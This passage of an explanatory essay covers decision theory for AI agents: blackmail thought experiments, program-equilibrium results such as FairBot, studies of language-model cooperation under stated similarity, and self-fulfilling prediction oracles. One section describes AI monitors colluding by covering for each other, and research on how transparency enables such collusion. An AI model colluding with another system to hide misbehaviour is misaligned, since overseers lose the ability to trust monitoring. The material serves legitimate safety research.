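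In their view, testing isn't enough, because a capable system may meet situations that its programmers never imagined. They cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a program was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit through variation and selection. In a simulation it would have done so, but on real hardware it turned tracks on its own motherboard into a crude radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. To trust an agent in untested situations, designers have to understand why its procedure picks good actions. That requires a definition of a good action, though it need not be one that a computer could run.

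### Two blackmailers

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show how the standard definitions could fail. In both, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market, and an honest researcher with its source code can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message.

In Evidential Blackmail, the agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there that would cost the agent $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then asks the agent for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. She explains this rule in her message but doesn't reveal which is true. As with the termite letter, paying would prove the bad news false. An EDT agent therefore expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays.

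A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on the scandal. An agent that would pay gets the message, and pays, whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss before any message arrives is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both her and the agent at least $150 million. After she releases it, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If she expects an agent to refuse,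 she doesn't release it, and that agent loses nothing.

Schwarz's objection to refusing blackmailers applies here too, since refusing doesn't help an agent that already faces the virus. But a designer chooses the agent's code before any blackmailer appears, and at that point CDT also recommends building an agent that refuses.

### Could the agent repair itself?

Even if CDT recommends building a different kind of agent, Soares and Fallenstein find that a CDT agent would rewrite its own code to become one only in some cases. Suppose it knows that someone is about to copy it and have it play the twin prisoner's dilemma against the copy. It expects a payoff of 1 if it leaves its code alone and 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and sees no reason to change.

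In a third case, Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the same virus, but she already holds the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. She will use that code to predict whether the agent will commit to refusing, and she will release the virus only if she expects the agent to pay. The agent should therefore commit to refusing. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect the old code or her prediction from it. If the virus is coming anyway, committing to refuse would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

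The agent would reach the better decision by asking what would happen if its original program chose to commit, both in the agent itself and in the researcher's prediction. This is reasoning about a logical counterfactual, and an agent that doesn't already reason this way has no incentive to start in time.

### A danger or a sign of confusion?

Demski and Garrabrant make the more modest claim that agents that know their own actions are worth studying because they reveal a confusion about what it means to choose. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will get into trouble by inferring their own actions. The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger amount of money, yet nobody can say in general how it should compare the two bills.

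People can choose well even when they have strange beliefs about the option they reject. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", and still take the $10. But a formal agent that believes something equally absurd about taking the $10 will take the $5 instead.

One could object that none of this applies to the AI systems people use. A language model doesn't choose its words by searching for proofs about its own output, and it has no explicit graph with a node for its algorithm. Training adjusts its parameters until its outputs score well, and nobody gives it a rule for evaluating the outputs it doesn't produce. If it never compares its output with the alternatives, a bad theory of how to make that comparison can't affect what it does.

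The problem remains even though this is a fair description of how people build language models. Training could give a model a tendency to pay blackmailers without an explicit rule, and a blackmailer only needs to predict that tendency. Models that write out their reasoning may also make the comparisons in words, and some programs do decide by proof.

### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's code. One of the simplest such programs, CliqueBot, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, but adding a single space to one's code would make both defect. FairBot is more flexible because it cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

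Levine explains how Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate. Let B be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose PA proves B. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and B is true.
2. This follows from the two programs' code, so PA can prove "if B is provable, then B is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

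An argument with the same structure led the five-and-ten agent to take the $5, but here the self-fulfilling proof leads to a good outcome. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot never compares payoffs, so it doesn't show how an agent can evaluate an action it won't take. It cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. The person who chooses which program to enter in the game compares payoffs beforehand. She can imagine entering a different program without contradiction, and because the opponent reads whatever program she enters, it is clear how the opponent's move would change.

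*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify the outcomes of many such games. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. One program in these games is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodBot does the reverse and cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though they cooperate by default, because the FairBot argument works equally well for the statement "both defect".

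What happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot had been an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system by swapping the two actions:

1. If one swaps "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. DupocBot and CupodBot are each other's mirror images, so they must make opposite moves.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It must therefore be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates.

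### When cooperation is collusion

Some safety methods have one AI system criticize or monitor another, and these methods can fail if the two systems cover for each other. The systems are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain by reporting the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. Cooperating then means staying silent, which is collusion. Levine warns that people may be unable to detect collusion between systems that can read each other's code.

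Real systems usually have only partial information about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information cooperation requires. They used eight short programs, each given a probability distribution over its possible opponents. A program cooperated only if the total probability of the opponents it was willing to cooperate with was above a set level, which they call its caution. Transparency is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

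When caution was 0.8, transparency was 0.47 and information was based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it as successful programs became more common. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for full cooperation. When programs required certainty, only full transparency produced full cooperation.

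Duclaux and colleagues also prove that reading code makes no difference if it doesn't reveal what a program will do. Suppose each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to its opponent but makes a different move. Then the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomize are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This suggests that designers could discourage collusion by limiting what AI systems can learn about each other.

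The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem about proof lengths, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates for real systems. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before their theory applies to large neural networks, but they expect language models to cooperate more when the models have more information about each other.

### How language models respond to similarity

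Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models cooperate more with players they believe to be similar. Nine models played five games, including a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave a similarity score between 0% and 100%, at first without explaining where it came from, and the team collected ten responses for each decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the results in the prisoner's dilemma were:

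| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but fell to 0% at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

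The models' written reasoning partly explains these differences. Some models treated the score as the probability b that the other player would make the same move, and usually assumed the other player would otherwise defect. With the twin dilemma's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. A few responses assumed the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as beyond its influence, as CDT does, even when the score was 100%.

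Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the models' reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Models appealed to their own payoff at every score and rarely mentioned the players' total welfare. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses.

The objection that trained systems don't use explicit counterfactuals is at least partly wrong. Nobody gave these models a decision theory, but they write out what would happen under each move, and they differ in what they hold fixed. This written reasoning may not be what produces a model's choice, but the scores clearly changed what most of the models did.

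The models were much worse at judging whether a score was relevant. In a second experiment, the prompt told five of them which test the score came from. Two of the tests compared random die rolls or coin tosses, which give no evidence about how the other player will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. In FDT's terms, the models added an arrow from their own choice to the other player's because of an irrelevant score.

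Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers often differed. When the score measured how often their answers agreed, they nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62. The higher payoff doesn't show that their beliefs about each other were accurate.

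There is also some evidence about models' attitudes to Newcomblike problems in general. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT. Caspar Oesterheld and others had reported the same trend in 2025. A 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln found that models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether the other player was the same model.

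EDT and FDT both cooperate with a sufficiently close copy in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model's cooperation there doesn't show which theory it follows. Evidential Blackmail would distinguish them, because EDT pays and FDT refuses. If the trend towards EDT in models' attitudes also appears in their actions, more capable models could be more vulnerable to that kind of blackmail.

### Predicting one's own answers

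Language models can also be wrong about much simpler counterfactuals. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven models three prediction tasks. In one, a model guessed from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then asked the model to change those details so that its answer would change, and checked by giving it the new details in a fresh conversation.

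On the income task, the changes reversed the model's answer 97% of the time on average, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little, and only 36% of the changes reversed the answer. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest effective change 2.9% of the time without that instruction and 14.9% of the time with it. The newest of these models are from 2025, so current ones may do better, though Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on these tasks.

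"What would I answer if this person were older?" changes the program's input, so anyone can find the answer by running the program again. The twins face a harder question, "What would happen if I gave a different answer to the same input?", which can't be tested that way. Still, an agent like Self-AIXI, which plans by predicting its own later choices, relies on being able to answer the easier question.

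### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by building systems that only make predictions and leave decisions to people. But people act on predictions, and their actions can make the predictions come true. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks such a system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. Suppose an answer of 10% would make the true chance 10%, and an answer of 90% would make it 90%. Both answers would be accurate, so a system designed only for accuracy could give either one, and its choice would determine the startup's chance of success.

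According to Heitzig, papers by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2024 and by Fornasiere and colleagues in 2026 suggest keeping the system from choosing among self-fulfilling answers by asking it a counterfactual question: how likely would the event be if the answer had no effect on the world? This supposition is possible, since someone could delete the answer before anybody read it.

Heitzig objects that the supposition is false whenever someone reads the answer, so the prediction describes the wrong world. In his example, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the system gives no answer. A system that ignores the effect of its answer reports 40%. But with the reactions Heitzig assumes, an answer of 40% lowers the chance to about 31%. An answer of 31% would lower it to about 23%, and further corrections would lower it towards 10%. The objection matters only when the answer affects the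 outcome, but those may be the cases in which people most want advice.

Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Roughly, the system reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the whole set or any part of it. If people react to a range in a suitably simple way, the answer for the startup is 10% to 40%, where 10% is its chance if the system gives no answer and 40% is the value at which the corrections stop. Another version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling value and gives 10% to 90%. The designer must choose a version, but can do so before anyone asks a question.

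To apply either version, the system needs to know what would happen after each answer it could give. Heitzig assumes that it has these estimates and treats each answer as a causal intervention, but leaves open how the system should estimate the consequences of answers it doesn't give. A deterministic system gives only one answer to a given question, so only the estimate for that answer can be checked against what happens. The other estimates could stay wrong indefinitely, like an agent's belief about a $10 bill that it never takes.
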